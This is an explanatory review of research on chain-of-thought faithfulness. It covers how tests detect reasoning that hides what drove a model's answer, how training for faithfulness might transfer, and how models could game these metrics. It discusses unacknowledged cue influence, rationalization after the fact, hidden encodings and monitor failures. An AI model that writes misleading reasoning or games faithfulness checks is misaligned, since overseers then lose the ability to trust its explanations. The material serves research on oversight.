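# Whether training for faithful chain-of-thought reasoning improves more than the test trained on

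## What faithfulness is, how it is tested and what counts as transfer

A language model writes text by predicting it piece by piece, and it answers many hard questions better if it first writes out some working, which is called the chain of thought. People read the chain of thought to learn why a model answered as it did, and developers use automated monitors, usually other language models, to flag passages in it that suggest cheating or other misbehaviour. Both uses depend on faithfulness, the degree to which the chain of thought accurately reflects what determined the answer.

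Chains of thought are often unfaithful. A model can base its answer on one thing in the prompt and write reasoning about another. Since 2023, researchers have devised many tests that catch such cases and have begun training models to pass them. This training can raise test scores a great deal, but it is unclear from the scores alone whether the model has become more faithful in general or has only learned to handle the kind of case it was trained on.

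In an invented example, a multiple-choice question asks why a glass bottle full of water cracks in the freezer. Option A is that the water shrinks as it freezes and pulls the glass inwards, and option B is that it expands and pushes the glass outwards. The model reasons that ice takes up more room than water and picks B. Then somebody adds a line to the prompt, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the model picks A. Its chain of thought is now: "Most materials shrink as they get colder. Water does the same when it turns to ice. The shrinking ice pulls the glass inwards until it cracks." The added line is a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so the cue changed the answer, barring chance variation between runs. A reader couldn't tell this from the reasoning, because it doesn't mention the professor.

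### Faithful, plausible, correct

Under the usual definition, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The bottle reasoning is unfaithful but fairly plausible, at least to a reader who doesn't remember the relevant school physics. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that had nothing to do with the prediction. They also conclude that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

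Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use answer keys, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. If the model had written "the professor says A, so I will go with A", its chain of thought would have been faithful even though its answer was still wrong. A model might also pick B because it memorized the question during training, then write a sound paragraph about expanding ice. That paragraph would be correct and plausible but unfaithful.

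No explanation in words will capture everything that happens inside a large network. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a purpose. Researchers still disagree about how much a chain of thought may leave out before it counts as unfaithful.

Monitorability, a concept related to faithfulness, is whether a particular reader can detect a particular behaviour from the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how the two can differ. They had a jury of three language models grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even a reference answer. Its exact accuracy was 42%, while always guessing the most common grade would have scored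 53%. In one case it unanimously accepted an argument about null characters overflowing a buffer that human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. Since the jury made these errors even with all this material, its failure is not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. A monitor's success is also only weak evidence that reasoning is faithful. In a companion experiment with authority cues, a monitor did well, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

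### Four families of test

Nobody can look up the true causes of a model's answer, so testers change something and see what happens to the answer. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training for faithfulness, sorts the common tests by whether they change the prompt, the chain of thought or the model itself. Other tests have an observer read the reasoning and predict the model's answer to a different question.

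#### Cue tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced tests that add a cue to the prompt in 2023. The models they tested are now outdated, but most later cue experiments derive from their work. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the 2023 experiments, in which the prompt contained worked examples whose answer was always "(A)". Models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on a new question without mentioning the pattern. The 2023 paper used three kinds of cue, and Chua and colleagues extended these to nine.

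Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the professor version of the test. The tester records the model's answer to the plain question, picks one of the other options at random, and adds a line saying that a Stanford professor favours it. Only cases where the model switches to the professor's option count. A second model then judges whether the chain of thought mentions the cue, and if it does not, the answer is classed as unfaithful. The bottle answer is unfaithful by this test, as were at least 80% of the switched answers in their experiments on three small open models, with each of three cue types. Their judge model agreed with their own reading only 80% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

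Checking only that the model mentions the professor is a weak test, because a model can mention a cue in passing. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, require the text to make clear that the cue is the main reason for the answer. From here on, "acknowledgement" means a statement that does this. They also improve the test of whether the cue influenced the answer. Removing the cue can miss an influence, because the model may by chance give the same answer without it, so they change which answer the cue favours instead. If the professor now favours C and the model switches to C, it is following the professor.

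Two rates come out of such a test. The cue influence rate is the share of cued questions on which the cue sways the answer, and the acknowledgement rate is the share of those swayed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. Turpin and colleagues combine them:

undetected influence = (1 − acknowledgement rate) × cue influence rate

Suppose the professor sways the model on 40 of 100 questions, and the model acknowledges this on 10 of them. The acknowledgement rate is then 25%, and 30 of the 100 answers are swayed without acknowledgement. Training can reduce the number of unacknowledged cases by teaching the model to ignore cues or to acknowledge them, which are quite different behaviours.

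#### Perturbation tests

Most of the tests that disturb the reasoning itself come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study's four procedures are described below as applied to the bottle example, with the professor still in the prompt.

In the early answering test, the tester cuts the chain of thought short, first to nothing, then to one sentence, then to two, and asks for an answer each time. If the model answers A at every cut, including the one that leaves no reasoning, its conclusion was fixed before the reasoning began. In the added-mistake test, another model corrupts one sentence, say to "Most materials swell as they get colder", and the tested model writes the rest. The corrupted text leads towards B, so a model that still answers A is probably ignoring what it wrote. The test works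 the same way even though the "mistake" here leads to the right answer. The filler-token test replaces the whole chain of thought with a row of dots. In the paraphrasing test, another model that has not been given the question rewords the opening sentences, and the tested model continues from them.

In the first three procedures, a changed answer counts as evidence of faithfulness. In paraphrasing it counts against faithfulness, because the meaning stays the same and so the answer should too. If the answer does change, the original wording might have carried hidden information.

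Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice datasets. They summarized early answering as the area above a curve that plots how often the model already gives its final answer against how much of the reasoning it has been given. A model whose answer never changes scores zero. The score was 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy grade-school science. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on the three easiest science sets. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely lowered accuracy.

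These results are from 2023 and from a model that is no longer advanced, but the procedures are still used, with adjustments. Zaman and Srivastava apply the filler test to single answers, replacing the reasoning with one "..." and counting it as faithful if the answer changes. If the model goes back to B without its reasoning, the bottle answer would pass this test, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the professor. Lanham and colleagues claimed only that each test rules out one way of being unfaithful. Altering the reasoning text can also change an answer that the model didn't work out from that text.

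#### Counterfactual simulation

A good explanation should let a reader predict what the model will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this. In one example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that a BLT would be hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there as well, but it gave the opposite answer.

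Chen and colleagues have a language model write related questions, discard those the explanation has no bearing on, and define precision as the fraction of the rest on which a reader's prediction from the explanation matches the model's actual answer. Precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80%, which they regard as low. It fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when they forced a model to argue for an answer it had not chosen, so the measure does pick up bad explanations. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not improve precision.

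For the bottle question, the obvious change is to remove the professor. An observer who has read the reasoning about shrinking ice predicts A again, but the model answers B. The tester could also ask whether an ice cube floats. An observer who believed the reasoning would expect it to sink, since a material that shrinks gets denser, but the model will very likely answer that it floats. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a language model as the observer, which makes the test practical to use in training. They also use a second observer who sees the answer but not the reasoning, because only the difference in how well the two predict shows how much the chain of thought helps.

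#### Parametric tests

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) objects to perturbation tests because deleting a sentence from the chain of thought leaves the knowledge in the model, which may simply fill the gap from memory. Its own test tries to remove that knowledge. The researchers split the chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, they start from the original model and briefly train it to assign that sentence a low probability, changing only the part of the network where earlier work had located stored facts. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without any reasoning. If the answer differs from the original model's, the sentence counts as faithful, and one such sentence is enough for the whole chain of thought to count as faithful.

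A model might change its answer only because unlearning damaged it in general. Tutek and colleagues check for this with 20 other questions from the same dataset. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of Meta's open models, more than 95% of those answers stayed the same on average, and the score on a general knowledge test barely changed. If the answer to the original question stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another good way to reach that answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound on faithfulness.

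In the bottle example, the tester would make the model unlearn "Water does the same when it turns to ice" and ask again with the professor's line still in the prompt. If the model still says A, there is no evidence that the answer depended on that sentence. The test can't detect the professor's influence, because no sentence in the reasoning mentions him and so there is nothing to unlearn. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, that parametric tests in general cover only what the chain of thought states. Different families of tests can therefore give opposite results for the same answer.

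### Training, and what counts as transfer

Attempts to raise these scores commonly use three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example responses, such as an answer to the bottle question edited to include "I lean towards A because the professor does". Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes it produce more of the kind that a scoring rule rewards.

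The same sampled chains of thought can be used for more than one training method. Sun and colleagues sample several per question and score each with one faithfulness test. They use the highest-scoring chain for supervised fine-tuning and pair it with the lowest-scoring one for preference optimization. Reinforcement learning needs far more samples per question. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) draws 128 responses to each version of a prompt, cued and uncued, but uses only 64 questions.

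Transfer is improvement on a cue, task, test or training stage that played no part in the faithfulness training. Sun and colleagues measure transfer from test i to test j by training a model on i, then subtracting the original model's score on j from the trained model's score on j. Any further training can shift a score a little, so the faithfulness training may not account for the whole difference. To correct for this, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a control model on its own answers to ordinary prompts without cues. The influence of cues held out of training fell from 43% to 38% in the control, and only improvement beyond that can count as transfer from the faithfulness training.

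How far a gain has transferred depends on how much the new situation shares with the training data. From near to far, the cases are:

1. New questions from the same dataset, with the same cue. The professor now has a view on why iron rusts. Hase and Potts, for example, mostly train on 1,000 questions from a dataset and test on 2,000 others.
2. New datasets. The professor turns up in a legal or an ethical problem. Imran and colleagues train on logic puzzles and everyday text completion and test on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines.
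3. New cues of the same sort, such as a user who writes "I think the answer is A". Hase and Potts keep six cues for training and six others purely for testing.
4. Cues that work in another way or sit elsewhere in the prompt. A black square may mark the right option in the worked examples and a wrong one in the question at hand. The conversation may contain an earlier turn in which the model seems to have answered A already. A cue can also argue against an option, like a fake code comment that labels B as incorrect.
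5. Other tests of the same family. The model trains on the adding-mistakes test and the tester scores it on paraphrasing.
6. Other families of test, as when a model that trained on a perturbation test takes the unlearning test.
7. Later training. The model learns to be faithful, then goes through further training for some other purpose, and the tester measures again.

The order reflects what the situations have in common on paper, and results may not follow it. Cue types differ greatly in strength. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that models follow four common types at rates from 4% to 98%. Chua and colleagues trained on a user's suggested answer, tested on eight other cues, and saw no obvious pattern in which cues the training helped with. It hardly reduced the model's habit of preferring an answer for its position in a list, perhaps because there is no cue text to learn to ignore.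 Most experiments also cover several of these distances at once. Chua and colleagues changed the datasets and the cues together, so the new questions might partly explain a weak result on a new cue.

Later training comes last because it changes the model as well as the test, and developers usually do keep training a model after teaching it to be faithful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour, including training for shorter chains of thought and optimization against a monitor. Turpin and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of pressure on purpose. They teach a model to acknowledge two cues, use reinforcement learning to reward it for following those two and five others, and then count acknowledgements again. The five other cues are held out from the faithfulness training,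 but the model does encounter them during reinforcement learning.

This matters because developers cannot list the influences in advance and train on each of them, and real prompts seldom contain a cue as clear-cut as a professor's opinion. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences that nobody had specified beforehand. They had a language model guess which features of job applications, loan requests and university applications might sway a decision, then varied one feature at a time and kept those that shifted decisions in seven models without appearing in the reasoning as grounds. These included gender and race, as in earlier work, as well as fluency in Spanish, proficiency in English and the formality of the writing. In the loan task, religion was varied by adding a single sentence, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants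 from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one such pair of applications, it never mentioned religion and instead discussed the applicant's debts, describing them as too heavy in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, though the figures were identical.

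## How a score can rise without more reliance on the reasoning

Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Each faithfulness test rewards a pattern in the answers and the text that faithful reasoning would produce, but other behaviour can often produce the same pattern. If training raises the score without making the model more faithful, the score has become a gamed proxy. This is more likely when the pattern is easy to produce. A useful check for each family of tests is therefore to find the simplest policy (a fixed rule of behaviour) that gets the top score.

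### The cheapest policy for each test

In a cue test, a model can reduce undetected influence to zero by ignoring every cue. That may be useful in itself, but the reasoning reveals no more than before about influences the model has not learned to ignore. The model can also reach zero by acknowledging every cue, writing "I lean towards A because the professor does" whether or not the professor's view affected its answer.

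An extreme version of constant acknowledgement defeats the Counterfactual Test (Atanasova and colleagues, 2023), in which the tester inserts a random word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can get a perfect score by repeating its entire input as its explanation. The paper also reports a milder case. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model failed the test least often, in 24% of cases, on a commonsense dataset where its explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question. On that dataset, the words it mentioned had almost no correlation (0.08) with the words that mattered. It failed more often on a dataset of sentence pairs, in 29% of cases, but the correlation was 0.41.

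Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call a measure α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though what the model mentions is statistically independent of what affected its answers. They prove that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, so a model whose mentions are completely uninformative can get a perfect score. They also prove that such a model can score no more than 0 on the correlation between mentions and effects.

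Hase and Potts deal with constant acknowledgement by also penalizing false alarms:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is how often an observer infers the cue's influence when the cue swayed the answer, and the false-alarm rate is how often the observer infers it when the cue did not. A model that acknowledges every cue scores 100% on both, which gives a G-mean of zero. On the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, the training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept the false-alarm rate below 3%.

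A slightly cleverer rule is to acknowledge the professor whenever the answer is the one he favours. If the tester always has him favour an option the model would not otherwise have picked, every match is a swayed answer and the rule is perfect. But suppose, with invented numbers, that he sways 40 answers out of 100 and the model would have agreed with him anyway on another 30. The rule catches all 40 and gives false alarms on 30 of the other 60, for a G-mean of 71%. Hase and Potts's second observer, who sees only the answers, could apply the same rule. In their main cue experiments, that observer's score stayed level while the score of the observer with the reasoning rose by 31 to 48 points, so the gain came from the reasoning text.

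A measure can still mislead even when it rules out trivial policies. Siegel and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model for concise explanations could raise its correlation score, because few of the inserted words mattered and so needless mentions lowered the score more than omissions did. In an invented example, 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A terse model mentions 30% of those 14 and 5% of the rest, and its correlation is 0.13. A thorough model mentions 80% and 40%, and its correlation is only 0.10, although it leaves out far fewer of the words that mattered.

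In counterfactual simulation, a model can score better by giving more predictable answers, without improving its explanations. When Hase and Potts trained on related questions written by a language model, they saw this on two of four datasets, one of everyday moral judgements and the other of legal questions. Predictions on these improved even for an observer who had not read the reasoning. On the other two datasets the reasoning did become more helpful, but its advantage grew only from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. A model can also raise its precision, as Chen and colleagues define it, by giving explanations that commit to very little. Their measure leaves out questions the explanation has no bearing on, so such explanations give an observer few chances to be wrong.

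In a parametric test, reasoning passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so longer reasoning has more chances to pass. Sun and colleagues also compute the share of sentences whose unlearning changes the answer. This removes the advantage of length, but a model could raise its score by leaving out harmless sentences that don't affect the answer. A model could also score well on either measure by being so unsure of its answers that a small change to its weights changes them. The usual check on unrelated questions would reveal a model that was this unsure about everything.

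For perturbation tests, Sun and colleagues record how far the probability of the original answer falls after an edit. *LIFT* (2025) uses a similar measure for reasoning that is cut short, subtracting the log-probability of the answer given only the steps before the cut from its log-probability given all the steps. A bigger fall means a better score, except in paraphrasing. The easiest way to score well is therefore to give the answer a high probability when the text looks whole and a lower one when it looks damaged.

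### Sensitivity without reliance

Perturbation scores mostly measure sensitivity, but people often take them as evidence of reliance. A model is sensitive to its reasoning text if changing the text changes the answer, whatever the new answer is. It relies on the reasoning if it works out its answer from the content, so that altered reasoning leads to the answer it implies.

A version of the bottle question with four options and no professor shows the difference. All the numbers here are invented. Option C is that the glass shrinks in the cold and squeezes the water until the bottle breaks. The model has already learned that water expands when it freezes, and it gives B a probability of 95% when a user asks for a bare answer. The probability rises to 97% if the model first writes a paragraph about ice. A developer now trains the model to be unsure whenever its reasoning stops early or contains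 garbled words.

| Reasoning given to the model | Before training | After training | A model that relies on its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, intact | B, 97% | B, 97% | B, 97% |
| Cut after one sentence | B, 96% | B, 40% | B, 55% |
| A third of the words garbled | B, 95% | B, 35% | B, 40% |
| Same meaning, new wording | B, 97% | B, 96% | B, 96% |
| A coherent argument for C | B, 94% | B, 91% | C, 92% |

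Before training, cutting the reasoning lowers the probability of B by 1 point, and garbling it lowers the probability by 2. After training, the drops are 57 and 62 points, larger than those of the model that relies on its reasoning (42 and 57). But the trained model still finds B from the question alone. It learned to recognize damaged text because training penalized confident answers when the reasoning was damaged. It already answered the intact examples correctly, so they created no pressure to change how it finds the answer. When a user asks for only the answer, in a format that doesn't look like a prompt with its reasoning missing, it still gives B a probability of 95%.

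In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) used a model with 20 billion parameters to write an explanation for each answer option, and trained a far smaller model to read the explanations and choose an answer. During training, they sometimes hid the explanations or replaced 30% of the word pieces with random ones. In those cases, the training target mixed the correct answer with an even spread of probability over all the options. When they tested the system with explanations written for a different question, accuracy fell by 2.62 points on one commonsense dataset and 1.55 points on a set of science questions. Without the training on hidden or altered explanations, the same system's accuracy fell by 0.88 and 0.35 points.

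Wang and colleagues read the larger fall as a sign of greater faithfulness, but the trained model in the table would show a larger fall too. Better evidence is that explanations written by people raised accuracy more for their model than for the comparison systems. A model that only checked for damage would gain little from a better explanation, so the training probably did produce some reliance. But the experiment is old, and the small model was reading another model's text, so it is weak evidence about current models that write their own.

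### Telling the two apart

Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning detects a model that reacts to any unfamiliar wording. It cannot show that a model relies on its reasoning, because a model that ignores its reasoning passes easily, as the untrained model does in the table. A more revealing test replaces the reasoning with a coherent argument for a different answer and checks whether the model gives that answer. If the model only stops answering B and switches between A and D, it is sensitive to the text but does not follow the argument.

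Many experiments check only whether the answer changes when the reasoning is edited. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose that a statement in the reasoning is irrelevant if the tester can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. This is a good way to find statements that don't affect the answer. But a model that becomes unsure whenever it meets a contradiction could also pass by changing its answer, so the tester needs to record which answer it changes to. The question also needs at least three options, because with only two, a model that abandons one answer has to choose the other, whether or not it has followed the argument.

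A changed answer can show that a model followed altered reasoning only if that reasoning leads to one of the available options. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, a model had correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. They changed the 24% to 20%, and the model continued to a result of 6%, which was not an option. It then chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% was slightly closer. Their test counts the changed answer as evidence that the model used its reasoning. The altered calculation had some effect on the answer, but without a 6% option, the test could not show whether the model followed it.

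An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret if the model keeps reasoning after the edit. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a model made to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. Its final answer was almost the same, with a similarity score of 0.97, which the paper takes as evidence that the reasoning was only a justification after the fact. That interpretation is reasonable if the later steps accepted the premise and the answer did not follow from them. But if the model openly rejected the premise and reasoned from there, it could have relied on its reasoning and still reached the same answer. Replacing the whole argument and allowing no further steps avoids this ambiguity.

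The replacement also has to read naturally. *LIFT* warns that an unnatural or inconsistent step can affect the later steps and the answer just because it is unlike the text the model usually processes. A clumsy argument for C might therefore make a model less confident in B even if the argument's content has no effect.

### Deciding first and copying the answer

A model can pass even the test with a coherent argument for C and still write misleading reasoning. Suppose the prompt again includes the professor who favours A. The model settles on A because he favours it, writes the paragraph about shrinking ice, ends with "so the answer is A" and copies that letter into its final answer. If a tester substitutes an argument for C that ends "so the answer is C", the model copies C. It passes because its final answer depends on the text, even though the text doesn't show how it arrived at A.

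Copying is easy because reasoning usually ends by stating the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that their model almost always did this, so they paraphrased only the earlier part of the reasoning. To find out whether the final answer comes from the steps or the last line, a tester can remove the conclusion or combine steps that support C with a last line that gives B. But a model that follows the steps may still have chosen them to suit an answer it had already picked. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls reasoning post-hoc when a model constructs the steps to rationalize a predetermined answer. In the bottle example, the professor determines the choice of A, that choice determines the argument, and the argument determines the final letter. Editing the argument tests only the last of these links.

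Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect how the model reached its decision, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the generated reasoning. They recommend measuring the two separately, since dependence on the text doesn't guarantee that the text is informative. Words could come to mean something different to the model than to people, or carry a hidden code. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) note in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that reasoning can also be necessary for the answer yet leave out information from the prompt that mattered. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the decision can still be faithful. For example, a model that remembers the answer and writes "I know this from a textbook" has described its process correctly.

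The copying problem is older than chain-of-thought training. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one network selects the important parts of an input and another predicts the label from that selection. When the two train together, the selection can become a code for the prediction. For instance, the selector might show the top corner of every X-ray it considers healthy and the bottom corner of every other one. The prediction then depends entirely on the explanation, even though a doctor learns nothing from that explanation. They propose judging the selection with a separate predictor that has learned to work from any subset of the input and so has no chance to learn the code.

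Wang and colleagues raised the same concern in *PINTO*, so they had the large model argue for every answer option. If it wrote only one explanation per question, it would have to commit to an answer early, and the small model would merely recover that answer. A model that writes a single chain of thought lacks this safeguard, but a cue test can reveal the problem if the model's argument and answer both change from A to C to match the professor's suggestion, without mentioning him.

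### Why varied training might still work

The shortcut policies don't carry over well from one test to another. Ignoring cues doesn't help a model when a tester swaps its reasoning, and acknowledging every cue produces false alarms. The model that becomes unsure at damaged text still answers B after reading a good argument for C. The copying model passes that test but doesn't mention the professor. To do well on all the tests, a model would need several tricks and a way to recognize which one to use. A faithful model could pass with one general habit, working out the answer in the text and stating what it rests on. If training tends to find the simplest policy that earns the reward, a sufficiently varied set of tests should lead to faithfulness, which would then transfer to tests not used in training.

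Some results fit this argument. In all five cases where Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the *PINTO* model was more accurate than the same system without damage training, by 0.3 to 3.9 points. They attribute this to faithful use of the explanations, but they measured only accuracy in these tests. Siegel and colleagues (2025) tested 75 general-purpose models and found that scores on all their faithfulness measures rose with accuracy on the task. This did not result from training on the measures, so gaming is an unlikely explanation. Siegel and colleagues caution that in the common-sense tasks they used, the explanation people find plausible is probably also the true one. A model could then look faithful just by imitating human explanations.

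Relying on the reasoning may not be the simplest way for a model to raise its score. Training starts from a model that can already answer many questions without its reasoning, so learning a few local tricks may be a smaller change than learning a new way of reaching answers. Other rewards can also discourage faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained for both faithful explanations and human approval might learn to be faithful except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. This policy is more complicated than consistent faithfulness, but it earns more reward.

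Hase and Potts's results leave the matter open. Their training carried over to cues it had not included, but they saw no transfer between cues and the related questions written by a language model. They suggest that faithfulness training may need a wide variety of data. Each model may have learned only its own kind of test. Hase and Potts trained separate models on the two kinds, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from both together.

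Success on a new test would not be conclusive either. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of outputs can show only that a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Even if an explanation passes, someone may later find an edit that exposes an inconsistency. The paper favours tests of the model's inner workings, which it compares to a lie detector that measures blood pressure. Siegel and colleagues (2024) reply that internal methods can mislead too. One method for identifying what a model takes to be true often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. They think robust measurement may need both kinds of test.

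### What each side predicts

If models mostly learn simple policies, scores should improve only on tests where the same policy works. Training on reasoning that stops early should help with reasoning replaced by dots, since both look damaged, but it should not make the model follow a coherent argument for C. This training could also make the model too reactive to harmless rewording. Sun and colleagues found that training on added mistakes often worsened the paraphrasing score. Training a model to ignore cues should help with text it recognizes as a cue but do little about other influences. Adding another test to the training should improve the score on that test but have little effect on the next new test.

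If varied training produces real faithfulness, scores should also improve on tests where the shortcut learned in training would lose points. A model trained on damaged text should follow a coherent argument to the answer it supports. A model trained to acknowledge influences on its answer should mention the professor when he changes the answer and not claim his influence when he doesn't. Scores on the remaining held-out tests should keep rising as training covers more kinds of test. This view does not predict much transfer from training on a single test, so a failure to transfer in that case is only weak evidence against it.

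## Studies that check the faithfulness tests themselves

A higher test score is evidence of greater faithfulness only if the test distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning. This is hard to check because nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with the test's results. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore describes existing scores as proxies. Researchers have still checked the tests by running several of them on the same models or by building cases in which they know more than usual about the model's reasons.

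### Different tests, different verdicts

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. A single model could score very differently from one test to another. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 passed a cue test on 1% of questions and the added-mistake test on 58%.

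Results from GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, show one cause of the disagreement. On the same dataset, it scored 100% on the cue test and on paraphrasing, and 0% on early answering, filler tokens and added mistakes. It got all five scores because its answer almost never changed, whatever the testers did to the prompt or the reasoning. An unchanged answer counts as a pass on cue tests and paraphrasing, but as a failure on the other three.

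Some of the disagreement is noise, since a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. Scores also varied considerably when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests on one task, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

Parcalabescu and Frank think all these tests check only self-consistency, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate mechanisms that happen to agree. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They say CC-SHAP has the same limit, though it gets closer to the model's inner workings.

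Accurate tests can also disagree if they measure different aspects of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that compares tests under training, concludes that they do measure different aspects. To check whether a test measures even one aspect accurately, researchers need cases where they know the correct verdict.

### Models with edited knowledge

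Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built such cases by changing what a model takes to be true. In their example, one version of a model takes Berlin to be the capital of France and another takes it to be London. Both versions answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. For the Berlin version, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation and the same sentence about London is unfaithful. A good test should give the Berlin explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs that a test ranks correctly its diagnosticity:

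diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

Random guessing would score 0.5. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by stating the false facts in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations instead of having the model write them. They tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2, on four tasks. The table shows results for two of the tasks.

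| Test | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Object counting, Qwen | Object counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

The filler-token test ranked most fact-checking pairs correctly on Qwen but most wrongly on Gemma. The paraphrasing test was the most consistent. It did significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of model and task, though never by much. No test did significantly better than chance on the multi-step reasoning task.

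The method depends on the edits working. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested which explanation in each pair the edited model assigned a higher probability. The faithful explanation was more probable in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half the analogy pairs, so results from the analogy task deserve little weight.

The graded scores in the table record how far an answer's probability moves. With yes-or-no verdicts instead, the four perturbation tests had a diagnosticity between 0.004 and 0.278 on Qwen. Ties probably explain much of why these values are so low, since a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same verdict and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Even so, a test that usually returns a tie is poorly suited to detecting a modest improvement from training.

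*CASE* uses filler tokens and early answering as its main perturbation tests, citing Zaman and Srivastava's comparison as evidence that these tests are among the most reliable. The gap between Qwen and Gemma suggests that each study should recheck its tests on the model it trains.

### Scores that follow accuracy

A perturbation score can also depend on how good the model is at the task. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied a measure from Lanham and colleagues, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had used it to compare models of different sizes, in place of the early answering and added mistakes tests, which take more compute. They counted a high share as unfaithful because the model didn't seem to need its reasoning.

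Weak models can score high on this measure just because they favour one letter. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options and asking again without reasoning:

corrected unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling

A model that always picks A scores 1, while one that always picks the right answer from four options scores about 4, because shuffling leaves the right answer under the same letter only a quarter of the time. Across three families of models, more accurate models looked less faithful on the corrected score, and accuracy explained 74% of the variation in that score, compared with 2.5% before the correction.

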